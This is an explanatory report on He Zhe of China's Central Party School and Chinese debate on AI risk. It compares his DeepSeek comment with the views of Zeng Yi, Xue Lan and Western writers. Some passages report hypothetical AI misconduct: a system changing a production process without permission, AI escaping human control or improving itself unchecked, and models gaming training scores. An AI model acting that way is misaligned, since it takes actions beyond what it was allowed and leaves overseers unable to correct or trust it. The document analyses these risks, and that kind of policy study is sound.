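# He Zhe of the Central Party School in China's debate on AI risk

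## He Zhe, the Central Party School and its audience of officials

He Zhe (何哲) is a Chinese scholar of government and a professor at the Central Party School in Beijing who writes about artificial intelligence, the state and society. The school is the Chinese Communist Party's top school for training officials, and its students run provinces, ministries and counties. Computer scientists, university policy scholars, companies and ministries also take part in China's discussion of AI risk, and He Zhe stands out among them mainly for working at the school. The public record is too thin to show that He Zhe's articles reflect what the Party thinks, or even what its officials hear.

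### Post, field and grant

In 2025, the journal *E-Government* (电子政务) published He Zhe's comment on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and open AI models had drawn worldwide attention that winter. The author note lists He Zhe as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the school's national governance department (国家治理教研部). It also credits a grant from the National Social Science Fund, a main source of state money for Chinese social science, for a project on the new information technology revolution and changes in the system of state governance.

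In the grant's number, 21BZZ041, 21 is the year of the award, B marks a general project (the fund's ordinary category) and ZZ stands for political science. About a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then, He Zhe had state funding to study what information technology does to government. General projects are respectable and fairly common. Holding one means that reviewers liked a proposal, not that the leadership commissioned the work.

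"National governance" is a young field in China, and He Zhe has helped to define it. *On the Construction of the Theoretical System of Socialist National Governance* (2024), published in the journal of the Tianjin Party School, distinguishes the field from political science, economics and public administration by its strong state perspective and its practical purpose of serving national development. He Zhe takes its central question to be how the Party leads public bodies and keeps adjusting the relations between government, market and society. He Zhe also approaches AI from the perspective of the state and its capacity to govern, and the author notes mention no background in building or testing AI systems.

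### The school and the people it trains

The Central Party School dates from 1933, when the Party ran it in its rural base area in Jiangxi. Mao Zedong, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping have each headed it. In 2018 the Party merged it with the National Academy of Governance, which until then had trained civil servants under the State Council, China's cabinet. The merged institution answers to the Party's Central Committee and keeps both names, and He Zhe's author note gives both.

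Where officials train depends largely on their rank. The Central Party School trains ministers and provincial leaders, and below them the officials who head departments or run large cities. It also trains county Party secretaries, who rank lower but govern places that often have several hundred thousand inhabitants. One of its best-known courses is for young and middle-aged officials (中青班) whom the Party is preparing for promotion. Party schools in the provinces, cities and counties train most other officials.

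The Party's personnel departments usually select officials and send them to these courses. A seminar for ministers and governors on a single theme may last a few days, while the course for younger officials runs for months. Trainees live at the school, attend lectures, read set texts, discuss them in small groups and make field visits. Party theory and "Party-spirit education" (党性教育), which means training in loyalty and discipline, take up most of the hours. AI shares the remaining hours with every other policy subject, though it can also come up in theory classes when trainees study a speech by Xi on AI.

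Provincial schools give some idea of how officials may be taught about AI. Global Times' *E.China's Zhejiang launches AI training for officials across the province* (2025) describes a four-month programme of ten expert lectures, with the stated aim of raising officials' AI literacy. A session at Zhejiang's provincial Party School on 18 March 2025 covered AI fundamentals and applications. Zhejiang is a rich coastal province with a large technology industry, and the curriculum in Beijing may differ.

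Staff of the Central Party School also reach officials in writing. The school has published a newspaper, *Study Times* (学习时报), since 1999, and officials across the country read it for policy arguments that are shorter and plainer than those in journal articles. Researchers also write internal reports (内参), which go to leaders and are never sold. A leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it and pass it to a ministry, and Chinese research institutes count such comments as a mark of success. These reports are probably a professor's most direct means of influence, but outsiders can see almost none of them.

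### What He Zhe is known to have done for officials

He Zhe's post and standing to supervise doctoral students are documented, though doctoral students are a different group from the officials on training courses. Teachers elsewhere in the Party School system are likely to read the article in the Tianjin Party School's journal, but it is a scholarly article on theory and deals with national governance at large. The comment in *E-Government* appeared in a journal about the use of digital technology in government, which probably has some officials among its readers.

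The author notes do not mention any lectures by He Zhe, and a few searches for courses or talks found none. These searches cannot rule lectures out, especially since much of the school's teaching is closed to the public. Some lectures to officials are reported publicly, however. *首都院士专家讲堂活动举办* (2026), a Beijing News report on a lecture day for officials in the capital, names the three main speakers on AI governance and ethics and gives the titles of their talks. Two were from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the third chairs the deep learning committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. He Zhe was not among the named speakers. The report also lists leading officials from the city's internet regulator, economic planning commission and justice bureau among the audience.

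Given the post, He Zhe presumably teaches officials, since the school's departments exist to do that. It would be a guess that this teaching covers AI, and a further guess that it includes He Zhe's warnings about it. Even a full syllabus would not show whether officials adopted He Zhe's views. A bureau chief may hear a lecture on AI risk and then return to a job in which superiors count the AI projects launched.

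### Safety, security and loss of control

Much of the Chinese discussion centers on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety", or systems behaving as intended, and "security", or protecting the state and society from threats. A chatbot that invents a drug dose is a safety problem, and a foreign intelligence service that steals government data is a security problem. An AI system that gives out instructions for a weapon is both, because it has failed to behave as intended and has endangered the public.

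Context usually makes the meaning of *anquan* clear, but not always. Xi used the word in several ways in his speech *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026, roughly "Building a just and reasonable global AI governance system together"). In the second of its four points, he asked for AI that is *anquan* and controllable, which most translators would render as "safe". Three sentences later, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan* in AI and put their own above that of others, where only "security" fits. Elsewhere he said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, where either English word would fit and a Chinese reader need not choose. Translating it as "safety" every time makes the speaker sound like an AI safety researcher, while using "security" every time makes him seem to care only about the state.

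"Controllable" (可控) needs the same careful reading. At a meeting of China's top leaders in April 2025, Xi called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and for a hardware and software base that is "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). The second phrase refers to a supply of chips and basic software that no foreign government can cut off. A system could be controllable in that sense and still fail to follow its operators' instructions.

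Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Qiu Lin, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong whose comment on DeepSeek follows He Zhe's in *E-Government*, applies this worry to government offices. Qiu expects AI to do most administrative work, with a few human officials left to set ethical rules and to intervene as a last resort when the AI cannot decide. Qiu sees a danger that people in this arrangement will complacently assume AI will always revolve around human beings, when an AI more intelligent than people could develop motives of its own. Despite that warning, Qiu's essay is mostly enthusiastic about AI in government.

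Other Chinese-language writers accept that people have this fear but doubt that law should start from it. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), distinguishes nearer problems, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, from the longer-range fear of losing control, in which AI weakens people's autonomy or even comes to dominate them. The essay objects that calls for early and strict regulation treat all these risks as if they would arrive at once and from one kind of system. The author would rather fit the rules to what particular systems can do at each stage.

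Existential risk is a narrower idea, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People often mention it together with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. Engineers might lose control of a system on one company's network, suffer heavy damage and rebuild. Someone could also use a perfectly obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills most people. Both occur if a very capable system escapes correction and people never regain control. The distinction matters when reading Chinese texts because an author who writes 失控 ("loss of control") may not mean extinction.

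### What the leadership has said about AI

The Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Party, holds a collective study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one policy issue, and then Xi gives a speech. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since October 2018. The state news agency Xinhua reported on it in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* notes in its introduction to the same text that the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important.

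The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Xinhua reported that Zheng explained the topic and made suggestions for work, without giving details. It gave nearly all of the space to Xi's speech, which dealt mostly with chips, basic research, data, talent and the use of AI in industry. On risk, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges, and asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, with systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Nobody outside the room can tell which of these points, if any, came from Zheng. Even a lecture to the Politburo itself, which Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has also given, leaves the lecturer's influence hard to trace, and the same caution applies to He Zhe.

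Xi went further in the speech of 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He repeated the list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added that their purpose was to keep AI always under human control. He called AI a tool that people should be able to trust. He distinguished risks that arise within AI itself from those that follow from it. Near the end, he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control (失控) must improve. That term does not appear in the published account of the April 2025 session.

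It is significant that a head of state named loss of control at a major international event, and it makes the topic safer for any Chinese official or academic to raise. But Xi did not name a test that models must pass or a body with the power to stop one. His definite pledges were about spreading AI, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Risk was one of his four points, and he did not mention extinction, which is also absent from the account of the April 2025 session.

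The speech reached Party members quickly and in simplified form. Yuan Xiuyue (2026), in *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？*, a China News Service commentary, quoted the lines on human control and loss of control in full. CCTV.com's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster's website, focused on three of Xi's metaphors and left out loss of control. One metaphor was a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The broadcaster explained that running fast stands for development, running steadily for *anquan*, and the reins for laws and ethical rules. Both pieces appeared in the study column of a website that the Party's Propaganda Department runs.

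The Party committee of Jishou University in Hunan used the July speech as study material for its meeting on 29 July, twelve days after Xi gave it. A year earlier, Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for all staff and students, listed the April session third among twelve required items. These are universities, and neither document shows what the Central Party School gave its own trainees. Since teaching Xi's speeches is a large part of the school's work, it would be very surprising if both texts were absent there. An official on a course in the autumn of 2026 could therefore have encountered the idea of AI escaping human control in Xi's own words, whoever was giving the lectures.

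## What He Zhe has written about AI and who cites it

He Zhe has been writing about AI and government since at least 2016. The latest known text, the 2025 comment on DeepSeek, closes with recommendations about how people will get access to AI and which devices should have it. In those recommendations, He Zhe names disruption of daily life and the social order as the danger, and does not mention human extinction or loss of control. The evidence about who cites He Zhe is limited to one article from about 2019.

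### The 2025 comment on DeepSeek

*E-Government* published He Zhe's comment in a group of short pieces on what DeepSeek's breakthrough meant for the development and governance of AI. He Zhe writes about "general AI" (通用人工智能), the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but applies it to large models that people can already use. Translating the term as "AGI" throughout would make the comment read like a proposal for regulating a future superintelligence, although much of it concerns products like DeepSeek's.

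He Zhe expects people to use AI much as households now use the power grid, plugging into a network that others run instead of owning a generator. He Zhe forecasts that companies will compete to supply AI while the standards for connecting to it gradually converge, first among companies and eventually at the national level. He Zhe calls such a system efficient and almost inevitable.

Qiu Lin expects models to be more scattered, with a personal model linked to everyone's phone and a separate one for each government department. The difference matters for safety because whoever runs a grid can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once. But DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and nobody can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. He Zhe's closing recommendations do not address this problem. He expects competition to produce common standards but does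 not propose using them to prevent harm.

The last recommendation is for laws and rules on where people may use general AI and who or what may connect to it. He Zhe thinks it inevitable that people will connect to large models through brain interfaces and wearable devices, and is sure that the public will accept humanoid robots connected to these models. But He Zhe expects a considerable challenge to traditional life and the existing social order once every digital device connects, and imagines a robot dog, or even a tree, that can talk with people and is cleverer than they are.

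This could happen without any malfunction or misuse. People have always been more intelligent than the objects and animals around them, and He Zhe worries that this would stop being true. The proposed remedy is to consider each new use separately (一事一议), make rules for it and proceed with caution. Chinese officials know the phrase from village public works, where residents decide on one project at a time.

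Oddly, the tree gets more scrutiny than the brain interface. A device that links a person's brain to a company's model raises obvious questions about privacy and manipulation, and calling it inevitable tends to end the discussion before lawmakers have started it. The doubts in this passage are all about objects, though He Zhe may still want rules for the interface, since the recommendation covers users as well as devices.

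Case-by-case law also takes time. Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025), in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* (roughly "Adaptive government in the age of AI"), estimate that technology is replaced every three to five years, while institutions usually need more than ten to adjust. They offer Shenzhen's trials of self-driving cars as a solution. The city lets companies test highly automated cars within a limited area and uses accident data to revise three to five of its standards for dividing liability every quarter. By their account, this cut the law's lag behind technology from five to eight years to 11 months. If that is right, He Zhe's method can work quickly for one product in one city, but it would be much harder to repeat for every kind of device that someone might connect to a large model.

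### Where loss of control comes in

He Zhe's talking tree is cleverer than people, so the comment does consider machines with more than human intelligence. However, the warning that such a machine could develop motives of its own comes from Qiu. The two pieces run on from each other, so readers could easily attribute this warning to He Zhe. Qiu uses the word 失控 ("loss of control") in the last paragraph of the essay, hoping that AI will drive society forward and not become an uncontrolled threat. He Zhe's recommendations don't cover an AI with aims of its own or how people would stop one.

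Other Chinese writing on government and AI does use the word, though sometimes for a different problem. Hu, Wu and Wang head a passage with "technology out of control" (技术失控), but the passage is mostly about companies hoarding data. In one of their examples, a food delivery platform uses its riders' location data to improve its algorithm but refuses to tell the traffic authorities which stretches of road have the most accidents. Here the government has lost control to a company whose software works as intended.

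They come closer to loss of control in the AI safety sense when they discuss an AI system that changes a production process without permission and causes an accident. Their answer is a "human veto", a fixed rule that people can always overrule the system. They do not explain how to make the veto work against a system that resists it, which AI safety researchers consider the hard part of the problem. Still, the veto addresses a disobedient machine more directly than anything He Zhe recommends.

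### The earlier articles

In August 2016, He Zhe published 人工智能时代的政府适应与转型 ("Government adaptation and transformation in the age of AI") in the journal *Administration Reform* (行政管理改革). This was five months after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and nearly a year before China's cabinet issued its national AI plan. He Zhe was therefore early to the subject, at least among Chinese scholars of government. The title treats AI as a change that government has to adapt to, but does not by itself show which dangers He Zhe had in mind.

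A second article, from 2018, is titled 人工智能会形成新的专制吗？ ("Will AI create a new despotism?"), with a subtitle about the history and future of human politics. It appeared in the Tianjin Party School's journal, which also published He Zhe's 2024 article on national governance. Chinese writers often use 专制, the word for despotism, when writing about emperors. China's constitution uses a different word, 专政, which has a positive sense, in the phrase "people's democratic dictatorship".

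Despotism through AI could mean that a ruler or a company uses obedient machines to watch and command everyone else, or that the machines themselves rule. Only rule by machines would involve loss of control. The title fits either reading and leaves open whether He Zhe's answer is yes. It does show that He Zhe had raised a large political danger in print years before ChatGPT, and a graver one than the upset to daily life in the DeepSeek comment. But a title and the end of a short comment on a Chinese success that many people were celebrating are too little evidence to conclude that He Zhe has grown less worried since.

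He Zhe has probably written other earlier work on AI, but these articles fit the field well. *人工智能与公共治理* ("AI and public governance"), a review of ten years of Chinese and foreign research, finds two main lines of work. Some scholars study AI as a new tool of government, while others study it as a source of risk that government has to manage. He Zhe has done both, and the DeepSeek comment moves from one to the other within a few paragraphs. The review maps topics by which keywords occur together, so it does not show whether He Zhe helped to set them.

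### Who cites He Zhe

Searches found no citation or download counts from CNKI, China's main academic journal database, for He Zhe's articles, so it is unclear how they compare with other papers from the same journals and years.

The one article known to cite He Zhe on AI lists both the 2016 and the 2018 pieces. Its other references cover jobs, crime, privacy, democracy and national security. Chinese journals usually number references in the order they first appear, and the 2018 piece comes directly after a paper on AI and deliberative democracy, so the author probably cited He Zhe for a point about politics. The references on extinction include a news report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a web article on twelve risks that could wipe out humanity, and a translation of *Our Final Invention* by the American writer James Barrat. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the author used He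 Zhe's work for AI's effects on government and other sources for human extinction.

Hu, Wu and Wang do not cite He Zhe, although their subject is very close to that of the 2016 article. This one omission means little, because their paper has only a couple of dozen footnotes, many of them on Western theory, and scholars often leave out relevant work.

Those footnotes are more useful for showing what a citation count would miss. Hu, Wu and Wang cite Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, as a representative of technological determinism, which they reject. They cite a study of how US federal agencies manage the risks of AI next to a remark about public participation in city planning. They also cite an article by Yu Jianxing and Zhou Xingyu as an example of Chinese research on digital government, then criticize that research in general terms. A database would record each of these as one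 citation, just as it would if they had built their whole argument on the work.

Citation counts would be an even poorer guide to He Zhe's influence on government. An official who reads an article on AI and then drafts a local rule has no reason to cite it, and Chinese regulations do not have footnotes. Download counts would include some of these officials, but also students collecting sources for a thesis and people who never opened the file.

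## How He Zhe's views compare with those of Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Western thinkers

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, two of the best-known Chinese voices on AI risk, both warn that people could lose control of AI. He Zhe's known writing has more in common with another part of Xue's work, on the laws, standards and institutions a society needs to use AI well. He Zhe is also closer to Western thinkers who stress institutions than to those who fear an AI takeover. The comparison is uneven because Zeng and Xue have spoken about extreme risks for years, while the evidence of He Zhe's views comes mostly from the recommendations at the end of a short comment on DeepSeek.

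### Zeng Yi and the risk of extinction

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. "We haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind," he said, adding that finding such reasons might take decades. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo of Chinese statements that favor cooperation. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence and so had reason to pick the starkest lines.

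Zeng sounded milder when writing for Chinese readers in 2023. He had just signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He explained in a column for Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that the statement was meant to find a steadier way to develop AI, not to obstruct it. In his view, developers have a duty to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, or at least to minimize the chance. His text appears under a heading that describes near-term risks as more urgent than long-term ones.

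Zeng gave his fullest recent account of his views at a public discussion on existential risk that US senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Xue was the other Chinese guest, and Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also spoke. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026) reported that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and that the Chinese speakers joined online. The China newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The transcript needs to be read with some care because Sanders asked leading questions and at one point restated Zeng's answer for him.

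Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Zeng sided with Hinton, saying there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe and no practical method for doing so. He added that people could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence, by misunderstanding today's systems, which process information without grasping what anyone means by love.

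Zeng gave two conditions for losing control of AI: people hand decisions over to it, and they can no longer tell whether, when and how to intervene, for instance because the system works too fast for anyone to spot the danger. He traced bad behavior in AI to its training data. His institute in Beijing had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for each, which led him to call AI a mirror of society.

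Zeng also argued from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that nobody may ever be able to prove an AI 100% safe. This overstates their results, which rule out only a general method that settles every case. Engineers can still prove particular properties of particular programs. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before moving to more powerful systems, doesn't depend on this argument.

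Zeng is more hopeful than his UN speech suggests. He told Krueger that they disagreed about the future, and described a society in which people, AI and animals live together. Because a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, he wants people to treat other species better so that AI can learn compassion from their example. He did not explain how a system that he says understands nothing would learn compassion.

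### Xue Lan and loss of control

Xue heads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, where he studies science and technology policy. In 2024 he co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" for *Science* with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper covers large-scale misuse and warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", as quoted by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

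Two years later, Xue repeated the concern to a Chinese audience in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He distinguished malicious use, loss of control, and AI's wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said both misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge. In particular, he feared a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. He said this stage "must be avoided", and that humanity must keep ultimate control.

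His proposals are modest compared with that fear. He described China's approach as "agile" in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the record of the Sanders event from his own institute, I-AIIG. He said regulators act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps and fix it later. They work with companies to find risks and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may be enough, except when the public interest is clearly in danger. His example was China's "temporary measures" for generative AI.

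Setting a rule and updating it later makes sense for fake news or a careless chatbot, where a bad first rule does limited damage. It works poorly for irreversible loss of control, because nobody could update the rule afterwards. Xue also proposed that the United States and China develop safety standards and emergency protocols together, which would help more, but he did not say at what point a company would have to stop.

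### He Zhe on the same questions

The table sets out what each of them has said. He Zhe's column covers only the DeepSeek comment.

| Question | He Zhe | Zeng Yi | Xue Lan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which danger matters most? | A challenge to daily life and the social order, in the DeepSeek comment | Human extinction, in the speech that MIRI quotes, though the Huanqiu column puts nearer risks first in urgency | Loss of control, in the interview that Pekingnology translated |
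| What causes it? | Every digital device connecting to large models, in the same comment | People handing over decisions and failing to see when to step in, in Pekingnology's transcript | AI improving itself without engineers, in the July interview |
| Who should act? | Lawmakers, though the comment names no agency | Developers, in the Huanqiu column, and independent scientists, in the transcript | Governments and companies together, in I-AIIG's record |
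| By what means? | Separate rules for each new use, in the comment | No superintelligence without evidence that it is safe, in the transcript | Fast, revisable rules and joint US-Chinese safety standards, in I-AIIG's record |

He Zhe and Zeng both imagine people living alongside something more intelligent than themselves. Zeng compares people to ants, which leads him to ask how the stronger mind would treat them. He Zhe imagines a talking tree that is cleverer than a person, and asks what would happen to ordinary life. His recommendations don't address what such an AI might want, whether AI could escape control, what developers owe the public, or whether China should work with other countries on these issues.

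He Zhe's remedy, a law on what may connect to a large model, could still help with Zeng's problem. If people lose control of AI partly by letting it make decisions, such a law is one way to stop them. It could bar connections to weapons or power stations as easily as to robot dogs. He Zhe does not make this argument, and the examples in the comment are much more domestic.

Xue comes closest to He Zhe in a speech on AI in society at a Tsinghua conference, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He Zhe compares AI to the power grid, and Xue compares it to the car. Xue said the car was a toy for the rich for its first decade or two. It changed society only once governments had built roads and there were driving licenses, traffic lights, insurance and filling stations. In his analogy, today's language models are like early engines, and shared standards for calling on them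 would work somewhat like traffic rules. He Zhe also expects common standards.

He Zhe and Xue Lan disagree about how much is already settled. He Zhe calls the grid almost inevitable and brain interfaces inevitable. Xue used the speech to attack the belief that technology determines everything. In one of his examples, California regulators told him that self-driving trucks were technically ready for long-haul routes, but that they did not expect to see them on the road soon because the drivers' unions were so opposed. On Xue's view, unions and lawmakers could keep brain interfaces off the market in much the same way. He Zhe leaves a society less room to refuse a technology, though more to set conditions on it.

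Xue's speech also shows why it is risky to infer much from He Zhe's silence. The speech covers chips, liability, auditing and public trust, and says that people should keep the final decision when they work with AI, but it does not discuss extinction or AI that improves itself. Tsinghua posted it on 30 July 2026, around the time People's Daily published the interview in which Xue called loss of control the most concerning risk. Someone who had only the speech would place Xue very close to He Zhe and miss Xue's main worry. He Zhe may also have written something equally alarmed elsewhere.

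Working at the Central Party School would not have prevented He Zhe from writing about catastrophe more as AI safety researchers do. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student in the school's politics and law department, takes a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as the starting point for an article on the minimum safety that AI systems need. Weng proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that tolerate faults. Weng's approach is much nearer to those researchers' thinking than anything in He Zhe's comment.

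### Routes to power

Xue has the most visible access to China's leaders. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He has also lectured to the Politburo, though other scholars gave the lectures on AI in 2018 and 2025. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, on which Zeng also sits. In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that called for ensuring that AI always stays under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai five years later. That may reflect the committee's influence, or his speechwriters may have reused a phrase that had become standard. Xue and Zeng still had a role in a body whose text officials could copy, while He Zhe is not known to have had a similar channel.

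Both men also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. According to Singer and colleagues, it debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. MIRI gives the date as June 2025, but that is when Carnegie published its study of the association, which had already held a launch event.

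CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its center. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, although some members do, and they think the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions. Their profiles of four notable figures behind the network cover Xue, Zeng, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, but not He Zhe.

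Xue can also reach Party members through the press. Besides the July interview, he appeared with two other professors on the newspaper's theory page, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Zeng's other platforms are more international, including a UN advisory body on AI and the Security Council briefing.

He Zhe's main advantage is the chance to influence officials through teaching. A committee chair can help write a national rule, but county and city officials decide how much effort to put into applying it, and the Central Party School trains some of them. That could matter a good deal for case-by-case rules, which need many local decisions. However, Xue's influence is at least partly visible in documents, while He Zhe's would depend on lectures about AI that nobody has shown took place.

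### Which Western thinkers He Zhe is nearer to

Western researchers disagree sharply about where the main danger lies. Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) recounts Hinton's warning to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, has also long warned of an AI takeover. One of his worries is that models may learn to game their scores, because training rewards them for scoring well, which is not quite the same as being helpful.

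The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades rather than a few years. In their view, its effects depend less on its capability than on how fast people and organizations can change. They favor policies that build resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb shocks.

He Zhe is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the DeepSeek comment, He Zhe attributes the danger to how society adopts AI and proposes law as the answer. This view also fits He Zhe's interest since 2016 in how government adapts. The match is loose, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow AI's effects, whereas He Zhe comes close to forecasting universal access. He Zhe also does not discuss resilience. He Zhe shares Hinton's assumption that machines will be more intelligent than people, but does not draw Hinton's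 conclusion.

Xue fits both groups. He signed Hinton's warning in *Science*, and his speech on cars closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A concern with institutions is therefore weak evidence that someone, whether Xue or He Zhe, does not fear a takeover.

There is no sign that He Zhe took any of this from Western writers. The recommendations on DeepSeek cite nobody, which is common in short comments of this kind. The 2018 article on AI and despotism is more likely to cite Western writers, since there is so much Western political theory on the subject.

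### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Dong's essay gives a reason to distrust how countries describe AI risk. It first appeared in China Daily, and a Tsinghua center led by Fu Ying reposted it. Dong asks why rival countries keep competing even though their scientists repeatedly agree that AI could threaten human survival. Dong argues that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon with its measurable blast, has no agreed danger, so whoever defines the danger gains power. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" makes American companies look indispensable, Europe's talk of ethics suits its experience as a regulator, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

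The Sanders event is some evidence for this. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. On the Chinese side, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that participants wanted AI governance treated as a global public good. Neither Xue nor Zeng used that phrase in the remarks that Pekingnology collected, though another speaker may have. Xue had earlier led the drafting of a Chinese report that describes AI safety as a global public good.

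Xue's emphasis also changes with the audience. In Washington he called it inaccurate to say that the United States and China were in an AI race, and proposed "safe zones" where they could cooperate. In People's Daily he said there was little reason to expect more from the United States on global governance, and that this made China's leadership more important. He ended the Tsinghua speech by describing AI's social foundations as a source of advantage in a long competition and a way for China to become a shaper of technology. These positions are compatible, since a country can compete and still want common safety standards. But someone who read only the Washington transcript would think Xue less interested in national advantage than he is.

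Dong's argument works less well for individuals than for governments. Zeng warned the Security Council about extinction, although if countries chose their risks by interest, Chinese scholars would avoid that subject and Americans would raise it. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes Sanders as departing from a view of AI that both American parties hold, and Christiano and Kapoor disagree about what to fear even though they work in the same country. Dong also accepts that a "constructed" risk can still be real, and wants technical research and contingency plans.

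Zeng uses "artificial general intelligence" for a future system that might see people as ants, while He Zhe's Chinese equivalent also covers today's models. Both could therefore support a call for laws on general AI while having quite different laws in mind. In the last paragraph of the comment, He Zhe also praises the wave of Chinese models for giving China and other countries a cheap, efficient basis for a "general AI society". In the recommendations before it, He Zhe does not try to define the danger for the rest of the world.
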